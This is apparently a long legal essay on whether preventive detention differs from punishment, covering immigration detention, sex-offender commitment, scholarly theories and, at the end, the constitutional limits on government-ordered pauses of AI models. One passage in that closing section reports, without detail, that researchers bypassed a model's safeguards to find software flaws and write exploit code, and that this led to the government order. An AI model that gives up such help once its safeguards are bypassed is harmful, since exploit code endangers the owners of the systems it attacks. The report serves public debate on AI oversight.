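A detainee can sometimes win without disputing the civil label. Kestutis Zadvydas was born to Lithuanian parents in a displaced persons camp in Germany and came to the United States as a child. After he served a sentence for a drug crime, the government ordered him deported, but Germany and Lithuania refused to take him. Kim Ho Ma, who had a manslaughter conviction, could not return to Cambodia because it had no repatriation agreement with the United States. The government argued that a federal statute allowed it to detain both men for as long as it chose.

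In *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001), the Supreme Court assumed that detaining noncitizens who had been ordered deported was civil and non-punitive, but still ruled 5–4 against the government. Justice Breyer wrote that detention to prevent flight makes little sense when there is no realistic prospect of deportation, and that danger could not justify indefinite detention without a further circumstance such as mental illness. To avoid a serious constitutional problem, the Court read the statute as allowing detention only for as long as reasonably necessary to deport someone. It presumed that up to six months was reasonable. After that, if a detainee shows good reason to believe that deportation is not likely in the foreseeable future, the government must rebut this or release the person. Justice Kennedy, in dissent, thought the majority had rewritten a clear statute.

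Zadvydas and the Minnesota detainees both complained of confinement without a likely end, but Zadvydas's case was easier to prove. Two foreign governments had refused to accept him, and the American government could not change that by reviewing his file again. Minnesota could always point to a release procedure and say that a particular person had not yet met its requirements. The Court could also resolve *Zadvydas* by interpreting a federal statute. Federal judges cannot rewrite a state commitment law that way, so Frank had to find a constitutional violation before he could order any change.

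The protection in *Zadvydas* applies after a final deportation order. Two years after that decision, in *Demore v. Kim*, the Court allowed the government to hold noncitizens with certain convictions during their deportation cases without a bond hearing. The majority stressed that this detention was short, relying on government figures of about five months for cases in which the detainee appealed. In 2016 the government admitted that these figures were wrong and that the average in such cases had been more than a year. The Court did not overturn its decision in response. In *Jennings v. Rodriguez* (2018), it held that the immigration statutes do not require periodic bond hearings, and left the constitutional question to the lower courts.

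Mandatory detention has since expanded. In January 2025, Congress passed the Laken Riley Act, which requires the detention of certain noncitizens who are in the country unlawfully and have been arrested for crimes such as shoplifting, even without a conviction. In July 2025, the Trump administration began to treat people who had crossed the border illegally as if they were still applying for admission, even if they had lived in the country for years, which made them ineligible for bond. The government's immigration appeals board adopted the same interpretation that September. Many federal trial judges rejected it, and the federal appeals courts disagreed about it.

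The Supreme Court is due to rule on this policy, and on whether prolonged detention requires a bond hearing, in the two cases it accepted in 2026. For now, the six-month presumption still applies to people whom no country will accept, but there is no equivalent limit for people whose deportation cases are continuing, because deportation remains possible and their detention therefore still has a civil purpose.

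### Restitution and the Court's 2026 test

The Court's most recent decision on the meaning of punishment, *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026), concerned restitution. Holsey Ellingburg robbed a bank before Congress passed the Mandatory Victims Restitution Act in April 1996. A judge sentenced him later that year and ordered him to pay $7,567.25 under the new Act. His debt would have expired in 2016 under the earlier law, but the Congressional Research Service recounts that the government demanded $13,476 from him in 2023. The Eighth Circuit held that restitution was not punishment, so the ex post facto ban did not apply. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the government agreed with Ellingburg, so the justices appointed a lawyer to defend the Eighth Circuit's decision.

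Justice Kavanaugh, writing for all nine justices, began with the statute's text and structure. Besides the "penalty" label and the need for a conviction, he pointed to restitution's place in the criminal code and the government's role as the opposing party at sentencing. Unlike a plaintiff in a civil lawsuit, the victim could not start or settle the process. A defendant who failed to pay could go to prison. Kavanaugh said these features together were enough to show that restitution was punishment, without deciding which were necessary.

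The Act also aimed to compensate victims, but a non-punitive aim made no difference if Congress also intended to punish. A detainee could use this rule to challenge a law whose legislature openly wanted both to punish offenders and to protect the public. The rule is of little use if the legislature was careful to avoid stating a punitive aim, because a footnote preserved the requirement of "the clearest proof" for laws whose text does not show an intention to punish. The opinion did not discuss civil laws that officials administer punitively, so *Seling* still governs that question.

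In his concurrence, Justice Thomas counted twelve factors in the Court's current approach to ex post facto cases, five for the legislature's intention and seven for the law's effects, and argued that legislatures could manipulate most of them. In his example, a legislature that retroactively fines people $10,000 for drinking coffee might avoid the constitutional ban by calling the fine civil, stating a non-punitive purpose and letting a health agency collect it. Thomas prefers an older test, based on whether the law imposes a coercive penalty for a public wrong. He thought the answer under that test would usually depend on whether the government or a private victim enforces the law.

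This could threaten civil commitment, since the government brings those cases and takes away a person's liberty. Thomas quoted an earlier opinion in which Gorsuch listed indefinite commitment among today's severe civil penalties. But Thomas also wrote the majority opinion in *Hendricks*, which treated past crimes only as evidence of present danger. If that is correct, commitment does not redress a wrong and would remain outside the ban even under his test. The concurrence does not resolve this. It also might not have helped Young, who complained about how officials ran the Center. Thomas now says that what matters is "what the law does", but in *Seling* he attributed conditions the statute did not authorise to improper implementation and refused to count them as effects of the law.

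## Is the line between regulation and punishment sound?

The courts that ruled against Andre Young and the Minnesota detainees gave the civil label great weight. That was reasonable only if the label marks a real difference between two kinds of confinement. A defender of the distinction could argue for it in four steps:

1. Punishment expresses blame for something a person has already done.
2. Preventive detention expresses no blame, because it responds to harm that a person might cause in the future.
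3. The special safeguards of criminal law exist to test whether a person deserves blame.
4. Preventive detention therefore needs other safeguards, which should test whether a person is dangerous.

Quarantine shows why the argument is attractive. A woman with drug-resistant tuberculosis needs an accurate laboratory test, and doctors who repeat it so that she can leave once she is no longer infectious. A jury trial to decide whether she is guilty would achieve nothing.

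The conclusion calls for different safeguards, but it does not imply that they may be weaker. In *The Limits of the Preventive State* (1998), Harvard law professor Carol Steiker complains that judges and commentators who decide that a policy is not "really" punishment tend to conclude "there is nothing wrong with it". She traces the habit partly to the Constitution's age. Its drafters knew the dangers of criminal punishment and wrote detailed rules against them, but modern police forces, prisons and mental hospitals came later. The text does little to limit what a government may do to prevent crime, apart from its general words about due process and unreasonable searches.

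### Punishment that looks forward

American criminal law often confines people for what they might do next, which is a difficulty for the first premise. "Three strikes" laws can impose a life sentence for a crime that would not otherwise carry one, and sentencing guidelines add time for a criminal record because repeat offenders seem the most likely to offend again. Paul Robinson, a criminal law scholar, argues in *Incapacitation of the Dangerous* that such measures disguise preventive detention as criminal justice. He thinks dangerousness cannot be punished, because punishment can only be for a wrong already committed.

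Robinson thinks that disguising preventive detention as punishment does harm in two ways. It treats individual offenders unjustly, and regular injustice deprives the criminal law of the moral credibility it needs to control crime. It also prevents crime poorly, because a judge who fixes a long sentence today has to guess how dangerous the offender will be in twenty years, whereas a civil system could check as time passes. Robinson would therefore stop judges from using incapacitation to set punishments, and would create a civil system that openly detains people because they are dangerous.

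His criticism does not undermine the first premise. It shows that legislatures ignore the difference between blame and prevention, and his remedy makes sense only if that difference exists. The remedy is more doubtful than the criticism. It depends on an openly civil system releasing people when they stop being dangerous, but Minnesota's openly civil programme did not fully discharge anyone in its first two decades. A legislature could also create the civil system and keep its long preventive sentences, so that the same person faced both.

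### Prevention that blames

The second premise has the opposite problem, since measures with a preventive purpose often have a punitive one as well. Steiker's best example is a 1987 Supreme Court case about a New York junkyard. Police officers entered without any particular suspicion, asked for the owner's licence and vehicle records, and found evidence of stolen cars. The Court allowed the search as regulation, reasoning that regulatory laws set rules for running a business, while criminal laws punish individuals for specific acts. Steiker answers that criminal laws also set rules for conduct, and that regulators also punish people who break theirs. New York's junkyard rules carried criminal penalties, and police officers enforced them.

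When detention has mixed purposes, legislatures can choose whether to call it regulation or punishment. Cato Unbound's *The Rise of the Preventive State* (2015) describes how this choice arose for sex offenders in the late 1980s. States had abandoned indeterminate sentences, so prison officials could no longer hold back prisoners who seemed likely to reoffend, and the rule against double jeopardy prevented states from lengthening old sentences. Civil commitment let states keep such people locked up without the constraints of criminal justice. On this account, the states turned to civil law because criminal law had stopped them, which is poor evidence that they had a different purpose.

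Steiker adds that detainees have an incentive to exaggerate in the other direction. A detainee who proves that the detention is punishment can "win and win big", because the court may strike down the whole scheme, while a substantive due process claim has few precedents to support it. Lawyers therefore recast every complaint as a claim that their client is being punished. She thinks this is why the justices in *Hendricks* focused mostly on punishment, although the Kansas Supreme Court had decided the case on due process.

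Defenders of the line can reply that some detention plainly involves no blame. Holding prisoners of war is the clearest case. As Klein and Wittes explain, the laws of war allow an army to hold captured soldiers only until the fighting ends, and forbid it to prosecute them for lawful acts of combat. The army holds them because their allegiance obliges them to go on fighting.

This reply answers the claim that all detention is punishment, but it does not show that every detention law with a preventive purpose expresses no blame. Commitment for sex offenders is a hard case. Kansas applied its law to people it called "sexually violent predators", and a jury had to hear about their crimes. That description is hard to hear as a neutral forecast. When Justice Kennedy warned in *Hendricks* against using commitment for retribution, he assumed that a court could tell when this was happening, but a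 legislature that wants both retribution and safety can pursue both through the same commitment law. The second premise is therefore true of some preventive detention, and a court has to decide whether it is true of the law under review.

### What criminal safeguards protect

Criminal safeguards protect liberty as well as testing blame. In *In re Winship* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases, and extended the rule to children accused of acts that would be crimes for an adult. The case concerned a twelve-year-old accused of stealing $112 from a purse, whom New York could have kept in a training school for up to six years. The Court gave two main reasons for the high standard. A conviction stigmatises the accused, and the accused may lose their liberty. Only the first reason concerns blame. New York had called its juvenile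 proceedings civil, but the Court did not accept this as a reason for weaker proof.

Nine years later, in *Addington v. Texas*, the Court allowed states to commit psychiatric patients on clear and convincing evidence. It doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove a prediction of danger beyond a reasonable doubt. This argument is uncomfortable because the difficulty of predicting danger is also a reason to fear mistakes. Kansas later required proof beyond a reasonable doubt in its commitment law and still won its case against Hendricks, so the higher standard does not make commitment impossible.

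Other safeguards do depend on blame. If the rule against double jeopardy applied to quarantine, health officials could not isolate a patient again after her infection returned. If the ban on ex post facto laws applied, a new quarantine law could not cover anyone infected before the law passed. The argument for the line is convincing for these two rules, which Hendricks relied on. It is much less convincing for proof, lawyers and the chance to question witnesses, since a person detained on a mistaken prediction loses as much liberty as one detained on a mistaken verdict.

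### Responsible people

Even if a state improved all its safeguards and could identify dangerous people fairly, the legal scholar Stephen Morse would still object to detaining most of them. In *Neither Desert nor Disease*, Morse (1999) observes that citizens of free democracies accept many limits on their liberty for the common good, yet find the power to confine dangerous people especially fearsome. He explains that people who can understand the law and choose to obey it are responsible agents entitled to make that choice, so the state should wait to see what they do. In his view, detaining them on a prediction treats them like dangerous animals.

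On this view, desert and disease are the law's two good reasons to confine someone for danger. Desert applies when a person has committed a crime, and disease when a disorder leaves a person unable to reason or choose normally. Morse's *Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders* (2004) acknowledges that this leaves a gap, because some dangerous people are responsible for their actions but have committed no crime or have finished their sentences. States have tried to fill the gap, not always openly. In *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy* (2011), Morse calls the commitment of sexual predators "blatantly punishment by other means" and would leave the gap open, while conceding that this will make the public somewhat less safe.

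Steiker shares part of his worry. She fears that "mental abnormality", the term the Court accepted in *Hendricks*, could cover almost anyone. The psychiatric manual Justice Thomas cited to show that Hendricks had a serious disorder also listed disorders caused by caffeine and nicotine. She also points out that Thomas described other dangerous people as "perhaps" better left to the criminal law, a word that would let a later court drop the requirement of a disorder.

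Prisoners of war are a counterexample to Morse's principle. A captured soldier is sane and responsible, and has committed no crime, yet almost nobody thinks an army must release him to see whether he fights again. The principle therefore needs an exception, but it can be a narrow one. The soldier's own government has ordered him to fight, so his captor need not guess at his character the way someone must when predicting that a released robber will rob again.

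Christopher Slobogin's *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* (2003) gives the fullest defence of detaining people because they are dangerous. He considers four objections: that predictions are unreliable, that the detention is disguised punishment, that people cannot know in advance what conduct will lead to it, and that it dehumanises them. He concludes that none of them justifies a complete ban, but he uses them to limit the government's power. Under his proportionality principle, a more severe government response requires a greater danger, so a risk that justifies a curfew may not justify detention. He would allow detention to replace or extend punishment only for people whom the threat of punishment cannot deter, because they do not realise that they are committing a crime or because even a severe penalty would not stop them.

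This last limit improves on the rule in *Hendricks* because it explains why the criminal law is not enough for a particular person, which a diagnosis may not do. It would still be hard to apply, since most people who reoffend after prison were not deterred on that occasion, and a state could argue that each of them was undeterrable. Steiker (2013), in *Proportionality as a Limit on Preventive Justice*, asks how far proportionality should reassure a sceptic, and notes that it too is hard to apply and has some less obvious drawbacks.

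### Equal danger without a charge

Sandra Mayson's objection, in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), concerns whom the state selects for detention. She imagines a state that runs a risk-assessment program at the office where people renew their driving licences. The program searches administrative data, mainly criminal records, for visitors with at least a 16 per cent chance of arrest in the next six months, and the state puts them in short-term detention. Most people would find this outrageous. Yet 16 per cent was the actual figure for defendants whom Florida's pretrial assessment classed as high risk, and courts commonly treat a high-risk score as a reason to keep a defendant in jail.

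The figures for other assessments varied widely. The chance of rearrest before trial was 10 per cent in the top bracket of the federal assessment, while the highest figure Mayson gives for a high-risk group is 42 per cent. Under the most widely used state assessment, people flagged as high risk for violence had about an 8 per cent chance of arrest for a violent crime within six months, so if a court detained a hundred of them, about 92 would not have been arrested for violence in that time. Arrest is an imperfect measure, since some crimes lead to no arrest and some arrests are mistaken, but the error would have to be very large for violence to be likely.

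Mayson argues that the state has no more authority to detain a dangerous person who faces a charge than an equally dangerous person who does not, which she calls the parity principle. Like Justice Marshall in *Salerno*, she accepts that the state may hold defendants to protect the trial, and she thinks this need has no bearing on whether it may hold them to prevent unrelated crimes. Nor does the need to protect the trial show that defendants have a weaker right to liberty, since the state can also detain a reluctant witness who has done nothing wrong. Probable cause does not give the state greater authority over defendants either, because the Supreme Court has treated it as necessary for holding someone until trial but never as sufficient.

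Marshall made a similar point with his example of the acquitted defendant, but Mayson's version is harder to answer because it does not rely on the presumption of innocence. Defenders can still say that a pending charge limits whom the state may detain and for how long. Mayson considers practical reasons of this kind and finds them "at best, incomplete". They explain why a state might prefer to start with defendants, but not why a risk too small to justify jailing a driver should justify jailing a defendant.

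Parity does not by itself favour liberty, because a government could satisfy it by detaining the drivers too. Mayson acknowledges that her principle permits pretrial detention at any level of risk that would justify detaining people who face no charge. She suggests, based on current law, that this level is at least a substantial risk of serious violent crime within six months. But the principle requires the public to apply the same standard to itself as to people accused of crimes, which is likely to raise the standard.

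Klein and Wittes would judge detention by necessity. They argue that American law avoids preventive detention except where legislatures and courts think it necessary to prevent grave harm, and then allows as much as the danger requires. They would ask whether the country needs any proposed new power and how to minimize mistaken detentions. This describes the law well, but governments tend to overestimate what they need. Klein and Wittes acknowledge that detention grows and shrinks with perceived need, and that past abuses included discrimination against unpopular groups.

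*The Preventive State* (2025), Law & Liberty's review of a book in which the lawyer Alan Dershowitz sets out a framework for preventive measures, argues that national emergencies are too varied for a general theory and that "good faith and common sense usually suffice". The Minnesota litigation is a reason to doubt that good faith is enough. The trial judge found that the programme was holding people who no longer met the criteria, although the appeals court found no malice in how officials ran it.

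### An older rule

In *Rethinking Preventive Detention*, forthcoming in the *UCLA Law Review*, Arulanantham argues that American courts once had a simpler test. Before the Second World War, the state could not use preventive detention to stop conduct that the criminal law could punish. If the government feared robbery, for example, it had to prosecute robbers. The rule prevented officials from avoiding the protections of a criminal trial by creating a separate system without them.

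Ahilan Arulanantham argues that the rule began to erode when the government imprisoned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. It disappeared over the following decades, as the Supreme Court upheld the detention of noncitizen members of the Communist Party and then the pretrial detention of people charged with federal crimes. He thinks the balancing of safety against liberty that replaced it is so flexible that it has legitimised nearly every detention scheme governments have devised.

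If he is right, the *Salerno* opinion looks weaker. One of the older exceptions Chief Justice Rehnquist listed, the detention of dangerous noncitizens awaiting deportation, rested on the 1952 Communist Party case. Rehnquist would then have cited an early departure from the traditional rule as evidence that no such rule existed.

The history conflicts with Klein and Wittes's account of broad old powers that legislatures later narrowed, though less than it first appears. Several of the old powers dealt with dangers that criminal law could not address. Catching smallpox was not a crime, a court could not convict a man too disordered to understand what he was doing, and captured soldiers had broken no law by fighting.

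Other old practices fit the supposed rule badly. Although violence was punishable, English and American magistrates could order a person who had threatened it to find sureties, people who pledged money that he would keep the peace, and could jail him if he found none. Arulanantham could answer that this was conditional release, with jail only for those who failed the condition, but a poor man without friends would have seen little difference. Colonial courts also refused bail to people facing the death penalty, and Mayson reports conflicting evidence about why. An English treatise of 1783 spoke of protecting the public from "atrocious offenders", while the jurist William Blackstone thought that no sum would keep a man from fleeing to save his life.

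These examples suggest that the old rule had exceptions or was less settled than the argument requires. The article is new, and other historians have had little time to test it. The rule's principle depends only partly on its age, however. Stephen Schulhofer, whom Steiker quotes, argued in 1996 that civil confinement is permissible "only as a gap-filler", for problems that the criminal process cannot address. Courts could apply that limit without guessing at a legislature's motives. A serious drawback is that Kansas would have had to release Hendricks, because child abuse is a crime and he was responsible enough for a court to convict him of it.

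### Two test cases

The competing positions are easier to compare on particular people. Imagine first a woman who carries an airborne disease that nobody can cure. She feels well, understands her condition and has harmed nobody on purpose. Then imagine a sane man who calmly tells a friend that he will kill his former business partner in June. The friend believes him, but he has bought no weapon and has not contacted the partner. The positions would lead to roughly these results:

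| Position | The carrier | The man who announces a killing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | The state may isolate her, since she cannot choose whether to infect people nearby. | The state must wait for a crime. |
| Slobogin | It may isolate her, in the mildest setting that works. | It may detain him only if punishment would not deter him. |
| Mayson | It may isolate her if it treats equally infectious people alike. | His risk matters, and a pending charge adds nothing to it. |
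| Arulanantham's older rule | It may isolate her, because illness is not a crime. | It must use the criminal law, because murder is one. |
| Robinson | Civil isolation is appropriate. | An open civil system could hold him if he is dangerous enough. |

All of them allow the state to isolate the carrier, which makes quarantine a useful comparison for governments. But their agreement depends on how the disease spreads. If she could infect others only through sex, she could protect them by her own choices, and the state could prosecute her for knowingly exposing someone. Her case would then resemble the man's. Justice Thomas's comparison between Hendricks and a contagious patient overlooks this difference, because Hendricks could harm a child only through his own actions.

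Even quarantine shows that a blameless detainee needs strong protection. New York isolated Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without symptoms, from 1907 to 1910. It released her on condition that she stop cooking for others, found her working in a hospital kitchen in 1915, and held her until she died in 1938, though nobody had convicted her of a crime. The danger was real, but other carriers remained free, and New York could have paid her not to cook instead of confining her for life.

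The man who announces a killing is a much harder case for defenders of the line. He would be detained to prevent the killing and not as blame for a past act, so the four-step argument classifies his detention as regulation. Yet existing law would not allow a state to commit him, because *Foucha* and *Hendricks* ordinarily require something besides danger. If he repeated his threat in a letter to the partner, prosecutors could probably charge him with a crime and ask a judge to detain him until trial. Mayson objects that the state would then have far more power over him, even though the partner would be in much the same danger as before.

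Before any charge, the police can also warn the partner and question the man, and in some states a court can take away his guns. Justice Stevens suggested in *Salerno* that the government might briefly detain someone who is virtually certain to kill, which would cover the days in which officers find out whether the man means it. They may find preparations that amount to a crime, or reasons to think he was only talking. If they find neither, Morse would release him and accept the risk, while Slobogin would ask whether he cared about going to prison. Under Morse's answer, the partner could be killed. Slobogin's answer is better if the man plans to die in the attack, because the threat of punishment cannot deter him, but the state should have to prove that he has such a plan, and calling the detention "regulatory" doesn't prove it.

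## A government-ordered AI pause under present law

Salerno and Hendricks could challenge their confinement in their own names. American law has not settled whether an AI system is a product, a service or something else, but the system is not a person, so only its developer and, to a lesser extent, its customers could challenge a pause. Their objections would concern property, business and speech. Courts have never given a company's freedom to sell a product as much weight as a person's physical liberty, so they would presume that a pause is ordinary economic regulation, and the developer would have to prove otherwise.

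According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), four states have passed laws to deny AI systems rights: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and, more recently, Tennessee. Legislators have introduced similar bills in twelve states. Idaho's law mentions AI only briefly, alongside animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Newer bills deal with AI directly, and some would declare it "non-sentient" and bar it from marrying, owning property or running a company. Oklahoma's House passed its version by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

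These laws change little at present, since AI systems already had no rights. They mainly stop judges from recognising an AI system as a person through case law. They cannot settle who counts as a "person" under the Fifth or Fourteenth Amendment, because that is a question of federal law, which a state statute cannot override.

### Pauses that companies choose

The Constitution restrains governments, so it does not limit a developer's decision to withhold its own model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. OpenAI did not have to hold a hearing or prove that the model was dangerous. A customer could at most have sued for breach of contract.

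An earlier OpenAI delay is harder to classify. On 26 June 2026 the company limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model widely only after the administration approved in July. Under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a case about nursing homes, the government is responsible for a private decision if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the government's. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had forced a competitor to withdraw its two newest models. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route, which comes close to a threat (S&P Global, 2026, reported the testimony). A court may never rule on such a request because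 the company best placed to sue also needs the government's goodwill for its next release.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The competitor, Anthropic, had released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

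Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductor equipment to China. This one required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Americans could still use both models under the letter, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. It kept the weights and restored access on 1 July. The result was in effect a pause, though the government had ordered something narrower.

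Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation on goods that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm considers both uses novel. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend controls to remote access. A Harvard Law Review blog essay adds that the regulation covers only certain countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country, and that Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use enabled by the models.

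The order's stated purpose was preventive, and Kessler testified that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that weaker models, including competitors' models, could do the same. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, and the government has not published an evaluation that contradicts its findings.

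The government gave Anthropic little process. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, took effect immediately and gave no details of the danger, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Anthropic had first received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. Accounts conflict on this point, since an unnamed official blamed the company for being unwilling to address concerns the administration had raised.

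Lutnick lifted the order in stages. On 26 June he let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained an additional filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

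No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on the ground that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers, but it dropped the case once access returned. The suit would also have faced an obstacle in the U.S. Code, which exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that normally requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. Constitutional claims probably survive, because the Supreme Court does not read a statute to bar them unless Congress has clearly said so. The Constitution therefore matters more to a developer facing an export order than it would in most disputes with a regulator.

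The administration has since drawn up what it calls a voluntary framework for releasing advanced models, but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers. Conner's earlier Center for American Progress article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but argues that Congress should require disclosure and judicial review.

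### Bills of attainder

A company that the government singles out can argue that it is being punished without a trial. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which the English Parliament had used to condemn named people to death. The American ban also covers lesser penalties. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Supreme Court defined a bill of attainder as a law that determines guilt and inflicts punishment on an identifiable individual without the protections of a judicial trial. A statute may therefore name the person it burdens, provided the burden is regulation rather than punishment.

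After Richard Nixon resigned as president in 1974, he made an agreement with a federal official that would eventually have let him destroy his White House tapes. Congress responded with a law that named him and put the tapes and some 42 million pages of documents in government custody. Nixon challenged the law and lost in the Supreme Court by seven votes to two. The Court called him "a legitimate class of one" because other recent presidents' papers were already in libraries or on their way there, and only his were at risk of destruction.

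The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied the opinion's three tests for punishment to a Russian technology company in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018). Kaspersky sells antivirus software, which needs deep access to the computers it protects. Congress banned the software from all federal systems in December 2017 because it feared that the Russian government could exploit that access.

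| Test | Question | *Nixon* | *Kaspersky* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | Does the burden resemble traditional punishments such as prison, banishment, confiscation or exclusion from an occupation? | No. The law provided compensation for any property it took. | No. Losing the government as a customer is not exclusion from a profession. |
| Functional | Considering how heavy the burden is, does the law reasonably serve a non-punitive purpose? | Yes. It preserved evidence for the Watergate trials and a historical record. | Yes. It protected federal networks. |
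| Motivational | Does the legislative record show an intention to punish? | No. | No. A few hostile remarks by legislators were not enough. |

The appeals court gave the functional test the most weight and applied it leniently. Congress did not have to prove that Kaspersky had helped Russian spies, or to choose the mildest effective measure. The law would have failed the test only if its burden had been clearly out of proportion to its purpose. The court also thought that burdens affect companies differently from people. A person whom Congress brands as disloyal suffers personal disgrace, while a company's reputation is a business asset. A burden on a company is therefore easier to classify as regulation than the same burden on a person.

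A law that paused a named AI model until its developer fixed a specified fault would very probably pass all three tests. In *Kaspersky*, the company lost one customer and could still sell to everyone else, whereas a paused model loses all its users, so that case does not quite settle the question. But in December 2024 the same court rejected an attainder claim by TikTok, a video platform that Congress had voted to ban nationwide unless its Chinese owner sold it. Letting a company end the burden, for example through a sale or a repair, helps to show that the law is preventive.

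The developer would have a stronger case if Congress denounced its executives and then permanently barred the company from AI work. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three federal employees whom a House committee considered subversive, because the law amounted to a permanent bar from government service.

None of this would have helped Anthropic in June, because courts have generally confined the attainder ban to acts of a legislature, and the order to Anthropic came from a cabinet secretary. This is an odd result, since Congress can name a company only after a public vote, and a court may then examine its motives, while an official can do similar damage in a private letter without facing the attainder tests.

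### Retaliation and the Pentagon dispute

A company can still challenge an official's motive under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to retaliate against people for what they say. Anthropic had already brought such a claim. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and contract talks collapsed in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk", a designation that would exclude it from military contracts. The Pentagon formalized it in March.

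Two statutes authorise such designations. According to the legal publication Lawfare, one gives the company thirty days' notice, a chance to respond and court review, while the other operates entirely inside the Pentagon, without notice. No American company was known to have received either designation before. The Pentagon used both statutes, so the litigation split between two courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March. She reasoned that officials could have stopped using Anthropic's product if they merely distrusted it, and wrote that the broader measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic". She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for publicly criticising its position, and that the lack of notice had probably violated due process. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation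 under the other statute while it considered the case, reasoning that a financial risk to one company weighed less than judicial interference with military procurement during a war. Neither ruling was final, and the appeals court's order did not decide whether the Pentagon had retaliated.

Lin's reasoning comes closer to an inquiry into disguised punishment than anything in *Hendricks*. She inferred the officials' motive by comparing the stated purpose with the breadth of the measures, much as Justice Breyer did in his dissent when he asked why Kansas had ignored milder options. She could do so because a retaliation claim depends on the officials' actual reasons and does not require "the clearest proof". But a developer that has said nothing the government dislikes cannot bring such a claim, however unreasonable the order.

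It is less clear whether the June order was also retaliation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the earlier feud makes it hard to tell a safety motive from hostility. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official attributed the order to a loss of trust and blamed the company's "recklessness". But Lutnick acted on a report of a specific weakness, and he lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards. An official who wanted to punish the company had reason to keep the controls in place longer. The evidence fits a preventive measure, carried out hastily and with poor legal support, better than a penalty, but the department could have removed much of the doubt by publishing its evaluation.

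### Speech, legal authority and fair procedure

Other constitutional limits apply even when nobody alleges punishment. *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (Rinehart, 2024) appeared a year after an open letter called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. Rinehart found no clear power to order such a halt in the Defense Production Act or the president's emergency powers, and concluded that Congress would probably have to pass a new law. He also cited two appeals court decisions, both arising from the encryption disputes of the 1990s, that treated computer code as speech. In one, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption software he had written.

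Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, read those decisions more narrowly. They note that Bernstein's case is not binding precedent, and they expect courts to protect the algorithms that researchers write but not a model's weights. The distinction is sensible because programmers read one another's code to learn from it, while nobody reads weights for what they express. It also favours the government, because a pause can stop a model from running without stopping anyone from publishing research. However, the text that people produce with a model is probably protected, so a court would be much more likely to strike down an order based on the political content of a model's answers than one based on its ability to break into computers.

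Even if the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher think courts would accept a licensing system with proper procedures. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) proposes building speech protections into any such system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. In film censorship cases, the Supreme Court has required a prompt decision and quick access to a judge, and the June letter provided for neither.

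Mark and Scher see a larger obstacle in the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. A worldwide licence requirement for a commercial model with hundreds of millions of users is plausibly such a matter, and the statute Lutnick relied on does not mention access to AI models.

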